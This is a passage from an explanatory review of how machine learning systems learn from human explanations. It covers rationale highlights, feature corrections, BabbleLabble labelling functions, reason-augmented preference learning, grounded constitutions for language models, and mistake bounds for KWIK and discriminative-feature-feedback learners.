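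Even perfect corrections can fail if the learner is unsuited to them. On the coloured squares, corrections had little effect on a linear classifier with a squared penalty on its weights. The same kind of penalty helped feature labels influence related words, but here it left the classifier using both rules. When the penalty instead favoured few nonzero weights, corrections pushed the classifier towards whichever rule the researchers chose.

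Seeing the reasons can also change what people believe about a model. Teso and Kersting showed 17 students three versions of a training session, with identical predictions. When the students saw no reasons, 35% thought the model had learned the right rule. That share rose to 65% when the displayed reasons converged on the right rule and fell to 12% when they didn't. *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (Ghai, 2023) found that explanations helped crowd workers judge how far to trust a model and led them to give richer feedback.

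This depends on the explanation being accurate. *Fine-tuning of explainable CNNs for skin lesion classification based on dermatologists' feedback* repeats a warning by Teso that explanations from a separate tool can be fragile and unfaithful to the model. A person might then correct a reason the model never used, or approve a model that relies on something other than the reason shown. LIME can give different explanations of the same prediction, so Teso and Kersting ran it ten times and kept the parts it highlighted most often. An earlier version of their paper, *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018), adds that a model's first explanations may be arbitrarily bad and could draw the user's attention to the wrong things, so it suggests hiding them for the first few rounds.

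A successful correction may also lower a model's measured accuracy. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, used the approach on a network that detected disease in plants. According to analytica-world's *Trust in AI but not blindly*, the network was highly accurate but relied on areas that plant experts considered irrelevant. After correction, its detection rate fell slightly. A misleading signal improves accuracy on data that contain it, so someone comparing the two versions by accuracy alone could easily keep the uncorrected one.

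### Sentences turned into programs

A highlight can't show that a word is missing, or that two names are close together. Hancock, Bringmann and colleagues (2018), in *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations*, let annotators give such reasons in a sentence. In one of their tasks, the annotator reads a news sentence with two marked names and decides whether it suggests the two people are married. A typical answer is "True, because the phrase 'her husband' is within three words of person 2."

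BabbleLabble converts a person's one-sentence explanation of a label into a *labelling function*, a small program that assigns a label when its condition holds and abstains otherwise. The explanation of one label thus becomes a rule that can label thousands of sentences nobody has read, though it can make mistakes.

The conversion is deliberately crude, using a parser with 200 hand-written templates to produce every program that the sentence could describe. If the annotator writes that "his wife" comes "right before" a name, "right" could mean "immediately" or "to the right", and the parser keeps both possibilities. Filters then discard any program that gets the annotator's example wrong, which eliminates "to the right" here. They also discard programs that give every sentence the same label or that duplicate another program. If several programs from one explanation survive, the system keeps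 the one that applies to the fewest cases.

The remaining programs often contradict one another. BabbleLabble estimates each program's accuracy from how it agrees and conflicts with the others, and gives less weight to those that conflict most. It then assigns each unlabelled sentence a probable label and trains an ordinary classifier on these labels. The classifier can learn cues that nobody mentioned. On a task about chemicals that cause diseases, the phrase "could produce a" became one of its strongest signals, though none of those words appeared in any explanation.

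Collecting 30 explanations took about as long as collecting 60 plain labels. The table compares the F1 scores of the resulting classifiers.

| Task | 30 explanations | 60 plain labels | Plain labels needed to match 30 explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Married couples | 50.1 | 15.9 | 3,000 to 10,000 |
| Chemicals causing diseases | 42.3 | 32.6 | 1,000 to 3,000 |
| Proteins and kinases | 47.3 | 42.1 | 150 to 300 |

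Hancock and colleagues describe this as a speed-up of 5 to 100 times, measured in number of answers. Since an explanation took twice as long as a label, the saving in time is about half as large. The explanations for the disease task were English translations of programs that experts had written for an earlier study, rather than explanations from people judging examples. Both methods also used hundreds or thousands of additional labelled examples to choose their training settings, including 2,796 for the task about couples. Somebody starting with no labelled data would need a way to choose these settings that takes less labelling.

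Plain labels work better than explanations once there are enough of them. With 1,000 labels the protein classifier scored 57.6, compared with 47.3 from explanations, because true labels are more accurate than the approximate ones that the programs produce.

Parsing errors had surprisingly little effect on the average score once the programs were filtered. Filtering raised the share of programs that matched what the annotator meant from between 10% and 23%, depending on the task, to between 84% and 89%. Without the filters, the average score fell from 46.6 to 31.2. With the filters in place, replacing the parser with a perfect one, simulated by hand, raised the score only from 46.6 to 46.8.

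One reason is that the annotators' rules were often not the best. One annotator explained that "husband" occurs right before the first person's name. The program that correctly captured this rule was accurate 13.6% of the time, while an incorrect program that looked before the second person's name was accurate 66.2%. When the researchers changed one element at a time in correctly parsed programs, they found a more accurate version in 57% of cases.

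Despite these findings, misreading could still do harm in a system that acts on a single sentence. BabbleLabble guards against this by combining about twenty or more programs per task and checking each against the example that prompted it.

Later work does not use hand-written templates. For *CLUES*, Menon, Ghosh and Srivastava (2022) collected explanations for 36 real and 144 synthetic classification tasks and trained a model to predict whether each explanation supports a given label. On new tasks, the model did up to 18% better, in relative terms, than one without explanations.

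### What a reason adds to a preference

In many systems, people compare two options instead of labelling one. The system uses these choices to learn a *reward function*, which scores any option by how much the person would like it. A comparison is easy to answer, but it may leave much about the person's preferences uncertain.

Suppose a rider is teaching a self-driving car, and only speed and distance from other cars matter. The weight on distance is w, and the weight on speed is 1 − w. The learner considers five possible values of w, from 0.1 to 0.9, and shows the rider two drives. Drive A is one unit faster than drive B and keeps two units more distance. The rider prefers A. Because A is better on both features, the rider would prefer it under all five values of w, so the answer rules none of them out.

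Now the rider adds, "mainly because of the distance". Speed contributes 1 − w to A's advantage and distance contributes 2w. The reason fits only the hypotheses where 2w is larger than 1 − w, so w must be above one third, which rules out two of the five hypotheses.

Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, use this kind of answer in a form that allows for mistakes. After each comparison, the system also asks which feature was most responsible for the preference. If R is a drive's total reward, the chance that the person chooses A is

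exp(β R_A) / (exp(β R_A) + exp(β R_B)).

The chance that the person names feature f is

exp(β θ_f d_f) / Σ exp(β θ_i d_i), summed over the features i,

where θ_f is the weight on the feature and d_f is the size of the difference between the drives in that feature. A larger β means a more reliable person, and the two formulas can use different values of β. The table applies the formulas to the example, with β = 2 for both and a 20% starting probability for each hypothesis.

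| Weight on distance | Speed's share of A's advantage | Distance's share | Probability after "A" | Probability after "A, because of distance" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 19% | 6% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 20% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 20% | 22% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 20% | 28% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 21% | 30% |

The choice barely changes the probabilities, while the reason makes the lowest weight about five times less likely than the highest.

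Suppose instead that drive A is one unit faster, but drive B keeps two units more distance. A reliable rider prefers B only if 2w > 1 − w, so the choice alone rules out the same two hypotheses, and "because of the distance" adds nothing. If a reliable rider values two features, their reason helps exactly when one option is better in both. With more features, it can also help in a trade-off, because several features may favour the chosen option.

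Basu and colleagues tested the method with seven driving features, such as speed and position in the lane. Ten participants answered 20 questions that also asked about features and 20 that did not. They then compared the two resulting cars in ten new situations and preferred the one trained with the feature answers 74% of the time. Training that car took more work from the participants because each question required two answers.

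In a pilot study, people also compared drives more reliably when they had to name a feature. The estimated β for comparisons rose from 1.6 to 5.65. For two drives half a unit of reward apart, this increase raises the chance of choosing the better one from 69% to 94%. Having to give a reason may have made people think harder, but the system had also chosen easier comparisons, between drives that differed in only a few features.

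*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) also uses what people leave out of their explanations. It treats the person as a teacher who mentions the features that matter to a preference. The system can then change the unmentioned features in the examples and assume the preference stays the same, which gives it extra training data, much as CAIPI's altered copies do. The paper notes that this may be difficult with text, where a property such as toxicity isn't easy to swap between two passages.

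Treating silence as evidence is also risky. A rider who explains a choice by distance alone may care a lot about not crashing, but have no reason to mention it when neither drive ends in a crash. *Talking Back* (2025) makes a related point about people who explain why two similar cases deserve different labels. Suppose someone says that case X differs from case Y because some property is much larger in X. A system could store this as two separate reasons, one for each case, but it would then lose the fact that the person was explaining a difference and so had no reason to mention anything the cases share. A property that someone names because it is true of one case and false of the other is a *discriminative feature*.

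### From reasons to principles

The methods above start with a list of features. No such list exists for a chatbot's replies, and people give their reasons in their own words. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) convert such reasons into a *constitution*, a written list of principles for training a language model.

Bell and colleagues give an example in which a user writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Two replies politely ask what this means, and the annotator prefers the longer one. The annotator's written reason is that the shorter reply seemed a little snarky and that asking the user to rephrase in English was dismissive. Without that reason, the choice would naturally be read as a preference for detail. As with the drive that was both faster and safer, the preferred reply was better in more than one respect, and the choice couldn't show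 which one mattered. An earlier method, Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI), has a language model guess principles from choices alone. Bell and colleagues' method, Grounded Constitutional AI (GCAI), uses the annotators' written reasons.

First, a language model rewrites each reason as one or more general principles. The system then groups principles with similar meanings, and a language model summarises the five most central ones in each group. Finally, the system scores each summary by having a language model use it to predict the annotators' choices. The number of correct predictions is divided by nine more than the number of cases where the principle was relevant. Adding nine to the denominator lowers the score most for principles that rarely apply. A principle that was right in all ten of its relevant cases would score 10/19, or 0.53, while one that was right in 80 out of 100 would score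 80/109, or 0.73.

Bell and colleagues call these principles *contextual*, because they come from reactions to particular replies. They argue that such principles are not enough, because people comparing a well-behaved model's replies rarely see anything dangerous to object to. Only 2.5% of the reasons in their data touched on safety and 0.7% on fairness. GCAI therefore adds *general* principles from a survey in which people described how AI should behave before they had used the models. Safety came up in 10.7% of the survey statements and fairness in 11.5%. Because the survey has no choices to predict, the system favours groups of statements that are close in meaning, as a rough sign of consensus. The final constitution had five principles of each kind.

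In a survey of 51 people, 41 personally preferred GCAI's constitution and 10 preferred ICAI's. The result was almost the same when they chose which should govern AI for the whole US population. Another 50 people, who rated the principles one at a time, were no more inclined to agree with GCAI's principles than with ICAI's, and they rated ICAI's as fairer, by 4.33 to 4.08 out of 5. Bell and colleagues conclude that people value how the principles in a constitution work together.

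The researchers also trained a small language model on each constitution. The two models scored almost the same on tests of knowledge and social bias. On 100 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, the researchers found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of the GCAI model's replies and 37% of the ICAI model's.

It isn't clear how much of this improvement came from the reasons, because GCAI used both the annotators' reasons and the survey, while ICAI used neither. All 70 survey responses that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured GCAI's constitution, and those themes were much more common in the survey data than in the reasons. A constitution built only from the reasons would have separated the two effects.

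Rewriting a reason as a principle can also change its scope. In one example, a user asked for an in-depth explanation of a topic, and the annotator preferred a reply that outlined how it would explain it. The resulting principle was "Provide a clear and detailed plan or outline to enhance helpfulness", which omits the user's request. Taken literally, the principle would apply even when a user wants a one-word answer. The omission is partly intentional, because the language model is instructed to leave out specifics. The scoring step might reveal that a principle often predicts the wrong choice, but only if the data contain enough cases where the principle shouldn't apply.

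### When the stated reason is incomplete or wrong

People may not know why they made a judgment, or may mention the first reason that seems good enough. The film reviews provide some evidence that their explanations are incomplete. A classifier trained only on the highlighted phrases did worse than one trained only on the rest of the text, so the annotators had missed, or not bothered to mark, a good deal of useful text. Some marked about five phrases per review and others up to eleven. But at least three-quarters of each person's phrases overlapped with one that somebody else had marked, so the reasons were not arbitrary.

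In four cases, however, one annotator highlighted a phrase as evidence for a favourable verdict and another highlighted part of it as evidence for an unfavourable one. One of the phrases was "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together". An annotator who has decided that the review is negative can point to the flaws, and one who has decided it is positive can point to the rest. A highlighted phrase therefore doesn't establish how the annotator understood it, though these cases don't prove that the verdict came first.

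In *Modeling Annotators*, Zaidan and Eisner (2008) treat rationales as uncertain evidence. They assume that the annotator has some true set of weights and chooses what to highlight partly by chance, and they infer the weights from the highlights.

The benefit of an explanation may not depend on the annotator's own reasons. *Automatically Generating Annotator Rationales to Improve Sentiment Classification* (2010) generated rationales by computer and found, unexpectedly, that they helped as much as human ones. Perhaps both mainly direct the classifier towards the opinionated parts of a text. If so, a program can supply the rationales in tasks like this one, and people's time is better used on questions where their answers would be harder to guess.

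A true and relevant reason can still make learning slower. With the coloured squares, marking only the corners as irrelevant reduced accuracy until the network had many more examples. This ruled out the corner rule without indicating the other rule, about the top-middle squares, which Ross and colleagues suspect is harder to learn. Marking everything except the corners as irrelevant let the network reach 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, instead of almost 10,000.

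When several features contribute about equally to a preference, a person who must name one as the main reason is close to guessing. Basu and colleagues simulated this situation and found that the learner did better when people could answer "I don't know". In a test with one set of true weights, this option raised the probability that the learner assigned to those weights after 40 questions from 0.012 to 0.016. The researchers then let the learner predict when people would say "I don't know", so that it could avoid those questions. To their surprise, the probability fell to 0.003, about as low as if the learner had never asked for reasons.

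## How many answers are enough: the mathematical bounds

The experiments described so far measured how much feedback helped on particular tasks. We can't infer from them how many answers a system will need over years of use, on cases nobody has seen yet. Learning theory provides limits on that number that hold for every possible sequence of cases, but only under strict assumptions about the learner and the person who answers.

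### Right, or "I don't know"

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) gave the name KWIK learning to a setting in which a learner may ask only about single cases and must never give a wrong verdict. The learner starts with a list of hypotheses that includes the right one. Cases then arrive one at a time, in an order that an adversary may choose. For each case, the learner either gives a verdict or says "I don't know" and receives the correct label. It succeeds if the number of "I don't know" answers stays below a fixed limit, however many cases arrive.

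Li and colleagues motivate KWIK learning with an agent that has to find the cheapest of three routes. It tries the middle route and records what each stretch costs. An ordinary learner fits a formula to these records, wrongly predicts that the other two routes cost more, and takes the middle route forever. A KWIK learner works out which costs its records already determine. They don't determine the cost of one stretch of the top route, so the learner tries that route and finds that it is cheaper.

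For a list of N hypotheses, the simplest KWIK method gives a verdict only when all the hypotheses consistent with the labels so far agree on it. Otherwise it outputs "I don't know" and receives the correct label, which eliminates at least one hypothesis. The right hypothesis is never eliminated, so the method can output "I don't know" at most N − 1 times.

In another example from Li and colleagues, a bar has one regular who starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a certain peacemaker is there too. The owner wants to predict fights from the list of people present. With ten regulars, there are 1,024 possible groups to learn about one by one, but only 90 ways to pick a troublemaker and a peacemaker, so the owner would have to say "I don't know" at most 89 times.

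For some problems, however, N − 1 admissions are unavoidable. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) considers problems in which exactly one of N cases deserves a "yes". An example is a lock with 1,048,576 possible codes. If an adversary presents the wrong codes first, each "no" rules out only one hypothesis. The learner can't safely answer "no" to the next code, because it might open the lock, so the learner makes 1,048,575 admissions.

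### Allowing a few mistakes

If the learner is allowed to make mistakes, it can answer "no" to every code until somebody corrects it, so it makes only one mistake. For other lists of hypotheses, it can give the answer that most of the remaining hypotheses give. Whenever that answer is wrong, at least half of the remaining hypotheses are ruled out, so a learner that starts with N hypotheses makes at most log₂ N mistakes. For 1,048,576 (2²⁰) hypotheses, that is at most 20 mistakes.

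The tank example shows a similar gap. Each hypothesis there was a list of features that a photograph must have. With n possible features, a learner that is allowed to make mistakes makes at most n + 1 of them, but a KWIK learner may have to admit that it doesn't know an answer on the order of 2 to the power n/2 times. For 40 features, that means at most 41 mistakes for the first learner and possibly something like a million admissions for the second.

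A learner can also mix the two. Suppose it starts with 1,048,576 hypotheses and may make one mistake. If at least 1,024 of the remaining hypotheses disagree with the majority, it says "I don't know". Whichever label it then receives removes at least 1,024 hypotheses, so this can happen at most 1,024 times. If fewer than 1,024 disagree, it follows the majority. If the majority is wrong, fewer than 1,024 hypotheses remain, and the learner can finish with the cautious KWIK method. In general, Sayedi and colleagues prove that a learner with N hypotheses and j allowed mistakes needs to say "I don't know" at most (j + 1) · N^(1/(j+1)) times.

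| Mistakes allowed | Most admissions needed, for 2²⁰ hypotheses |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,575 |
| 1 | 2,048 |
| 3 | 128 |
| 4 | 80 |
| 20 | 0 |

They compare this to a well-known puzzle about finding the highest floor of a building from which an egg survives a fall. With one egg, you have to start at the bottom and go up a floor at a time. With two eggs and 100 floors, about 14 drops are enough, because you can risk breaking the first egg to find roughly the right part of the building.

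All these figures assume consistent answers. If people label the same case differently on different days, the learner can only estimate how often they would say "yes". For a single repeated case, the KWIK bound is 185 admissions of ignorance if the estimate must be within ten percentage points of the true frequency with 95% confidence. The figures also assume that the right hypothesis is on the list, which was not true for the learner whose hypotheses involved only brightness. MIRI adds that KWIK methods work only for very simple sets of hypotheses, such as small finite lists.

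### Counting the possible replies

A yes-or-no label is about the smallest answer a person can give, so a richer reply might settle more. Suppose each question has A possible replies. After T questions, the learner can have seen at most A^T different sequences of replies. If two hypotheses lead to the same sequence, the learner can't tell them apart. Identifying any one of N hypotheses therefore requires A^T to be at least N, or

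T ≥ log N / log A.

For 2²⁰ hypotheses, the learner needs at least 20 yes/no answers, or 4 answers with 32 options each. It can reach these minimums only if every question splits the remaining hypotheses into equal groups.

Kulkarni, Mitter and Tsitsiklis (1990), in *Active Learning Using Arbitrary Binary Valued Queries*, proved the yes/no version for a learner that may ask any yes/no question. They also showed that the learner can achieve the minimum by numbering the hypotheses in binary and asking for the digits of the right one's number, one at a time. Accepting a learner that fails almost half the time lowers the limit by less than one question.

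The counting limit hardly restricts answers in ordinary language. A vocabulary of 1,000 words gives 10³⁰ ten-word sequences, so one sentence could in principle pick out one hypothesis among 10³⁰. But the person and the learner would need to agree on which sequence stands for which hypothesis. The questions in the binary scheme have the same flaw, because a person who wants a tank detector can't say whether the seventh digit of their preferred hypothesis is a one.

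### Questions about many cases at once

Kontonis, Ma and Tzamos (2024), in *Active Learning with Simple Questions*, look for questions that are powerful but easy to state. Their learner can describe a region and ask whether all the cases in it deserve a given verdict. Suppose the cases are points on a sheet of paper, and a hidden straight line separates the positive ones from the negative ones. The learner draws two crossing lines that divide the points into four roughly equal groups. The hidden line can pass through at most three of these regions, so at least one region contains only one kind of point. The learner asks of each region "Are these all positive?" and "Are these all negative?", and so settles about a quarter of the points with at most eight questions.

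For a million points, repeating this on the remaining points takes about 50 rounds, or 400 questions. Asking about single points can require a number of labels proportional to the number of points. However, to answer "yes" truthfully, the person has to know about every point in the region, which may mean looking at very many of them.

More complicated concepts may need more complicated questions. Kontonis and colleagues measure complexity by the *VC dimension*, the largest number of cases to which a set of hypotheses can give every possible combination of verdicts. For any set of hypotheses with VC dimension d, they construct region questions with a VC dimension of at most 6d, and on the order of d · log n of these questions are enough to label n cases perfectly. They also prove that for some sets of hypotheses, if the regions have a VC dimension of (d − 2)/3 or less, the number of questions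 grows as a power of n. In the worst case, a person can avoid a huge number of questions only by answering ones about as complex as the concept. But if a concept sets a permitted range for each of several quantities, much simpler regions are enough.

A person can also search for a useful case instead of judging one the learner has picked. In *Search Improves Label for Active Learning*, Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues (2016) give an example in which the positive cases fill one unknown interval between 0 and 1. A learner that tolerates errors on a thousandth of the range may need on the order of 1,000 labels, because its queries can keep missing the interval. Once a person supplies a positive case, the learner can find each end of the interval by repeated halving, with about ten labels per end. In practice, a random batch of text will probably contain no hate speech, but a person can find some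 with a simple web search.

In their algorithm, the learner asks for a case that every hypothesis in the version space gets wrong. Such a case proves that the right hypothesis is missing, and the learner moves on to a richer set of hypotheses. For the learner whose hypotheses used only brightness, a photograph of a tank in deep shade would be such a case, because no cut-off that fits the earlier pictures would label it "tank". If the third set in the sequence is rich enough, the algorithm needs at most 13 searches, along with some ordinary labels, to get the error down to a thousandth. The learner therefore doesn't have to start with the right hypothesis, provided that the person finds the shady tank.

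Other results suggest that the best form of question depends on the problem and on how far learning has progressed. Klasner and Simon compared questions with a limited number of replies to requests for a counterexample to a complete hypothesis. For problems where learners can match the proven limits, limited-reply questions gave more information early on and counterexamples gave more later. In *Universal Rates for Interactive Learning* (2022), Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues studied how fast errors fall as answers accumulate. They found that interaction speeds up learning, and that in important cases ordinary label questions are enough for this benefit. Their limits on how fast errors can fall apply to every kind of yes/no question.

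### Explaining why two cases differ

Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues, in *Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (2018), give one kind of explanation a precise meaning and prove how many mistakes a learner can make with it. Each round goes as follows:

1. A new case arrives, such as a seahorse.
2. The learner gives a verdict and cites a similar case it has seen before. It might answer that the seahorse is a mammal, like the horse.
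3. If the verdict is right, nothing more happens.
4. If it is wrong, the teacher gives the correct verdict and a discriminative feature. Here the teacher replies that the seahorse is a fish, because it lives in water.

The teacher only has to separate a group of fish that includes the seahorse from a group of mammals that includes the horse. "Lives in water" can do this, even though it doesn't separate all fish from all mammals, since whales live in water too. This question is easier to answer than a request for a feature label, which has to hold for a whole category. For example, stripes distinguish a zebra from a horse, even though they are a poor sign of a zebra in general because many animals have them.

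The theory assumes that m of these groups, called *clusters*, cover all the cases. All cases in a cluster have the same verdict. For any two clusters with different verdicts, at least one feature is true of every case in one and false of every case in the other, and the teacher names such a feature. The learner doesn't know the clusters or how many features exist.

Any decision tree fits this description. If a tree has m end points, the cases that reach each end point form a cluster, and the question where two paths split gives the feature that separates their clusters. If any two cases differ in some feature, any consistent set of verdicts also fits, because we can treat every case as its own cluster. But then m equals the number of cases, so the bound is useless.

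The clusters also correspond exactly to rule lists in which each verdict has one or more rules, each rule is a list of conditions, and any two rules with different verdicts contradict each other on at least one feature. Learning rules of the form "this and this, or that and that" from labels alone is computationally intractable in general, but a very simple algorithm can learn them with discriminative features.

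### One rule for each cluster

The learner keeps the first labelled case as its default example and builds up a list of rules. Every rule has a verdict, a list of conditions and the example that prompted it. The algorithm has four steps:

1. If the new case meets all the conditions of some rule, give that rule's verdict and cite its example.
2. If this verdict is wrong, add the opposite of the teacher's feature to the rule's conditions. After the seahorse, the horse's rule gains the condition "does not live in water".
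3. If no rule applies, give the default verdict and cite the default example.
4. If the default verdict is wrong, create a rule with the correct verdict. The new case is its example and the teacher's feature is its only condition.

Each mistake adds exactly one condition to the list, either by extending an existing rule or by starting a new one. The number of mistakes therefore equals the total number of conditions. To show that there can be no more than m² mistakes, we only need to bound the number of rules and the length of each.

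The learner creates at most one rule per cluster. The teacher's features are true of whole clusters, so a rule covers the entire cluster its example came from. The learner creates a new rule only when a case fits none of the existing ones, so that case must come from a cluster without a rule.

Each rule has at most m conditions. It starts with one and gains another only when a case from a different cluster wrongly meets all its conditions. The new condition then excludes every case from that cluster. There are only m − 1 other clusters, so the rule gains at most m − 1 more conditions. With at most m rules of at most m conditions each, there are at most m² mistakes.

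This argument holds for any number of features, even infinitely many, and for cases in any order. With 100 clusters, the learner makes at most 10,000 mistakes, even if it sees a billion cases. If the teacher uses only k features, no rule can have more than k conditions, since a rule never contains both a feature and its opposite. The limit is then km, or 1,000 mistakes for 100 clusters and ten features. The limit is therefore lower when the teacher reuses a few features than when the teacher thinks of a new one each time.

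The bound of m² is close to the algorithm's actual worst case, since Dasgupta and colleagues describe a case in which it makes at least (m − 1)(m − 2)/2 mistakes, or 4,851 for 100 clusters. Dasgupta and Sabato (2020), in *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback*, proved that for any algorithm, the worst-case number of mistakes grows at least in proportion to m². In their construction, each pair of clusters has two candidate features that might separate it, and each correction reveals the right one for a single pair. With 100 clusters there are 4,950 pairs, and any learner makes at least 618 mistakes on average.

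### Fourteen mistakes among 101 animals

Dasgupta and colleagues ran the algorithm on a standard data set that describes 101 animals by 21 yes/no features and sorts them into seven categories. The first animal was a frog, so "amphibian" became the default label. The learner then labeled the herring an amphibian, like the frog. The teacher, a program with access to the correct answers, corrected this to "fish" and gave "no legs" as the reason, which produced the rule "if it has no legs, it is a fish". The learner next mislabeled the sea snake as a fish, like the herring, and the correction "no fins" changed the rule to "if it has no legs and has fins, it is a fish".

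The run ended after 14 mistakes with the rules below. An animal gets the verdict of the first rule whose conditions it meets.

| Conditions | Verdict | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No backbone, not six legs | Other | Worm |
| Gives milk | Mammal | Girl |
| No legs, fins | Fish | Herring |
| Two legs | Bird | Hawk |
| Not aquatic, not six legs | Reptile | Tortoise |
| No backbone, not airborne, doesn't breathe air | Other | Lobster |
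| Not aquatic | Insect | Housefly |
| Tail, no legs | Reptile | Sea snake |
| None of the above | Amphibian | Frog |

The list contains 14 conditions, one from each mistake. It also divides reptiles into land and water animals, although nobody told the learner to do so. If its nine groups are the true clusters, the bound allows up to 81 mistakes.

The sea snake accounted for two of the 14. The first correction taught the learner that the herring's rule didn't cover the sea snake, but didn't create a rule for reptiles. When the sea snake came up again, the learner called it an amphibian. Remembering the verdict on each corrected case would be an obvious improvement.

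This was one run, meant as an illustration, and the teacher picked at random among the features that distinguished the two animals. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that a person might choose better features. The tortoise's rule, for example, would wrongly label any salamander that lives entirely on land a reptile. The rules fit these 101 animals but might misclassify a 102nd.

### The best possible learner

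The m² bound applies to one way of describing concepts. In *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes*, Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato (2025) ask how well the best possible learner could do on any problem with this form of feedback. They start from a *teacher class*, the set of all teachers the learner considers possible. Each teacher is defined by a verdict for every case and the feature they would name for every pair of cases with different verdicts.

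The *DFF dimension* is the greatest number of rounds for which an adversary who picks the cases and corrections can force the learner to be wrong every time. The adversary must succeed whatever verdict the learner gives and whichever earlier case the learner cites, and its corrections must always be consistent with at least one teacher in the class.

Bar Oz and colleagues prove that this number is also the lowest mistake limit that any deterministic learner can guarantee. To achieve it, the learner works out, for each earlier case it could cite, the largest dimension that could remain after a correction, and chooses the reply that makes this smallest. Each mistake then lowers the dimension by at least one.

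Their main example has R groups of cases, each defined by up to M conditions, and a default verdict for everything else. Its dimension is at most RM, and exactly RM for some problems. Suppose a forum bans 20 kinds of message and defines each by three conditions. Its moderation system would make at most 60 mistakes, because every correction reveals one of the 60 conditions. This limit holds only if the moderator always names a condition from one of the definitions, since an incidental difference between two messages would reveal none of them.

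A second example shows how much an explanation can add to a label. Every case has infinitely many yes/no features, and one unknown feature decides the verdict. The learner starts with two labelled cases, a "no" whose features are all false and a "yes" whose features are all true. It answers "no" to every new case, citing the all-false case, until it makes a mistake. The teacher then names the deciding feature. The learner makes no more mistakes after that, and the DFF dimension is 1.

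With labels alone, the same problem has no finite bound on mistakes. An adversary can always find a case that splits the remaining features into two infinite groups, one predicting "yes" and the other "no". It then declares the learner's answer wrong, which still leaves infinitely many features, so it can repeat this forever and make the learner wrong on every case.

This gap comes entirely from the teacher's choice of feature. Any feature that is true of the new case distinguishes it from a case where all features are false. If the teacher named one of these features at random, the reply would be true but would give no information beyond the label.

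### When the teacher makes mistakes

Real teachers misjudge cases, and some cases don't follow simple rules. A penguin or a platypus, for example, may not fit clusters that work well for other animals. Dasgupta and Sabato therefore allow a limited number of *exceptions*, cases where the label or the feature doesn't follow from the clusters.

The original algorithm could handle exceptions if each one had its own cluster, but this can break the other clusters into many pieces, because a single feature must separate each cluster from the exception. Suppose the right answer is "no" for every case except the one that has none of the features. A case that has only feature 1 and a case that has only feature 2 differ from the exception in different features, so they can't share a cluster. With 10,000 features, a single exception turns one cluster into at least 10,001.

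Dasgupta and Sabato's algorithm instead adds a condition only after enough cases have supported it, and deletes rules that grow too long or receive too many inconsistent corrections. The number of mistakes still doesn't depend on the number of features, but it grows with the square of the number of exceptions. *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Sabato, 2022) gives a simpler method with a much better bound. It follows the original algorithm, except that a new rule starts with no conditions and the learner deletes any rule that reaches m conditions. A sound rule needs at most m − 1 conditions, one for each of the other clusters, so a longer rule must result from an exception. With e exceptions, this method makes at most m(m − 1) + me mistakes.

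If each cluster has its own verdict, the learner can tell from the correct verdict which rule needs repair. In that case, a third algorithm, which makes some choices at random, averages at most 2m(m − 1) + 6e mistakes. The table compares the three limits for ten clusters, assuming for the first algorithm that no two exceptions are alike.

| Exceptions | First robust algorithm | Simpler algorithm | One cluster per verdict |
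|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 90 | 180 |
| 10 | 600 | 190 | 240 |
| 100 | 13,200 | 1,090 | 780 |

The simpler algorithm must be given m in advance. Sabato also gives a version that doesn't need m, with the same bound up to logarithmic factors. For ten clusters and ten exceptions, the bound rises from 190 mistakes to about 326,000 if the logarithms are natural, so the result is mainly of theoretical interest. When cases arrive at random and a fixed share of them are exceptions, another of Sabato's algorithms has an error rate that approaches that share.

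Bar Oz and colleagues extend the question to every teacher class. For a problem with DFF dimension d, the learner runs the optimal algorithm and restarts it after every d + 1 mistakes. With a perfect teacher, the algorithm makes at most d mistakes, so each restart means at least one exception has occurred during that run. With e exceptions, there are therefore at most e restarts and at most (e + 1)d + e mistakes in total. The same restart strategy works for a wide range of other interactive methods.

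An exception therefore adds roughly d mistakes, and for some problems no learner can do much better. Bar Oz and colleagues prove this using a cryptographic method of splitting a secret into parts. In their construction, d corrections together reveal the right hypothesis, but d − 1 reveal nothing beyond the labels. The corrections also have to concern the same cited case. If the teacher has mislabelled that case, the learner can make d mistakes because of it before finding out.

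This rules out a general *no-regret* guarantee, under which the learner's mistakes in excess of the teacher's errors would become a negligible share of all cases as the run continued. With d = 10, a teacher who errs on 2.5% of cases can force the learner to make mistakes on about 22.5% of them. Learning from labels alone avoids this problem when its own dimension is finite, because each extra wrong label then adds little more than one mistake.

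The result describes the worst case, and some problems tolerate errors better. Under the original assumptions about clusters, for example, an exception causes only about m mistakes even though d is on the order of m². Nobody yet knows which properties of a problem determine how well it tolerates errors. But anyone who hopes to settle many cases with one answer should expect some wrong answers to cause many mistakes.

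### Who does the work

All the mistake bounds hold for any order of cases, so nobody has to predict what a system will encounter. However, they limit only the number of mistakes, not when they happen. The last mistake may come after a million correct verdicts, and the system will have acted on it before the teacher can explain it. Where one error could be disastrous, a limit of m² errors gives little protection, and a KWIK learner may be preferable even though it outputs "I don't know" many times.

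Somebody also has to notice each mistake. A KWIK learner flags the cases it is unsure of, but a learner that relies on corrections gives every verdict with the same confidence. A person in the teacher's place would have had to check the verdicts on all 101 animals to find the wrong ones. The theorems' count of 14 answers excludes this checking and the time each answer takes.

One reviewer raised a related objection in NIPS's published reviews of *Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (2018), writing that the method seemed to shift the entire effort of building the model to the user. The rules contain only features that the teacher supplied, and the learner merely arranges them. The reviewer expected a learning system to be more active and to rely on the user only occasionally. After reading the authors' reply, the reviewer still found the learner too passive but accepted that naming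 a feature isn't much harder than giving a label and that the paper had a point in its restricted setting.

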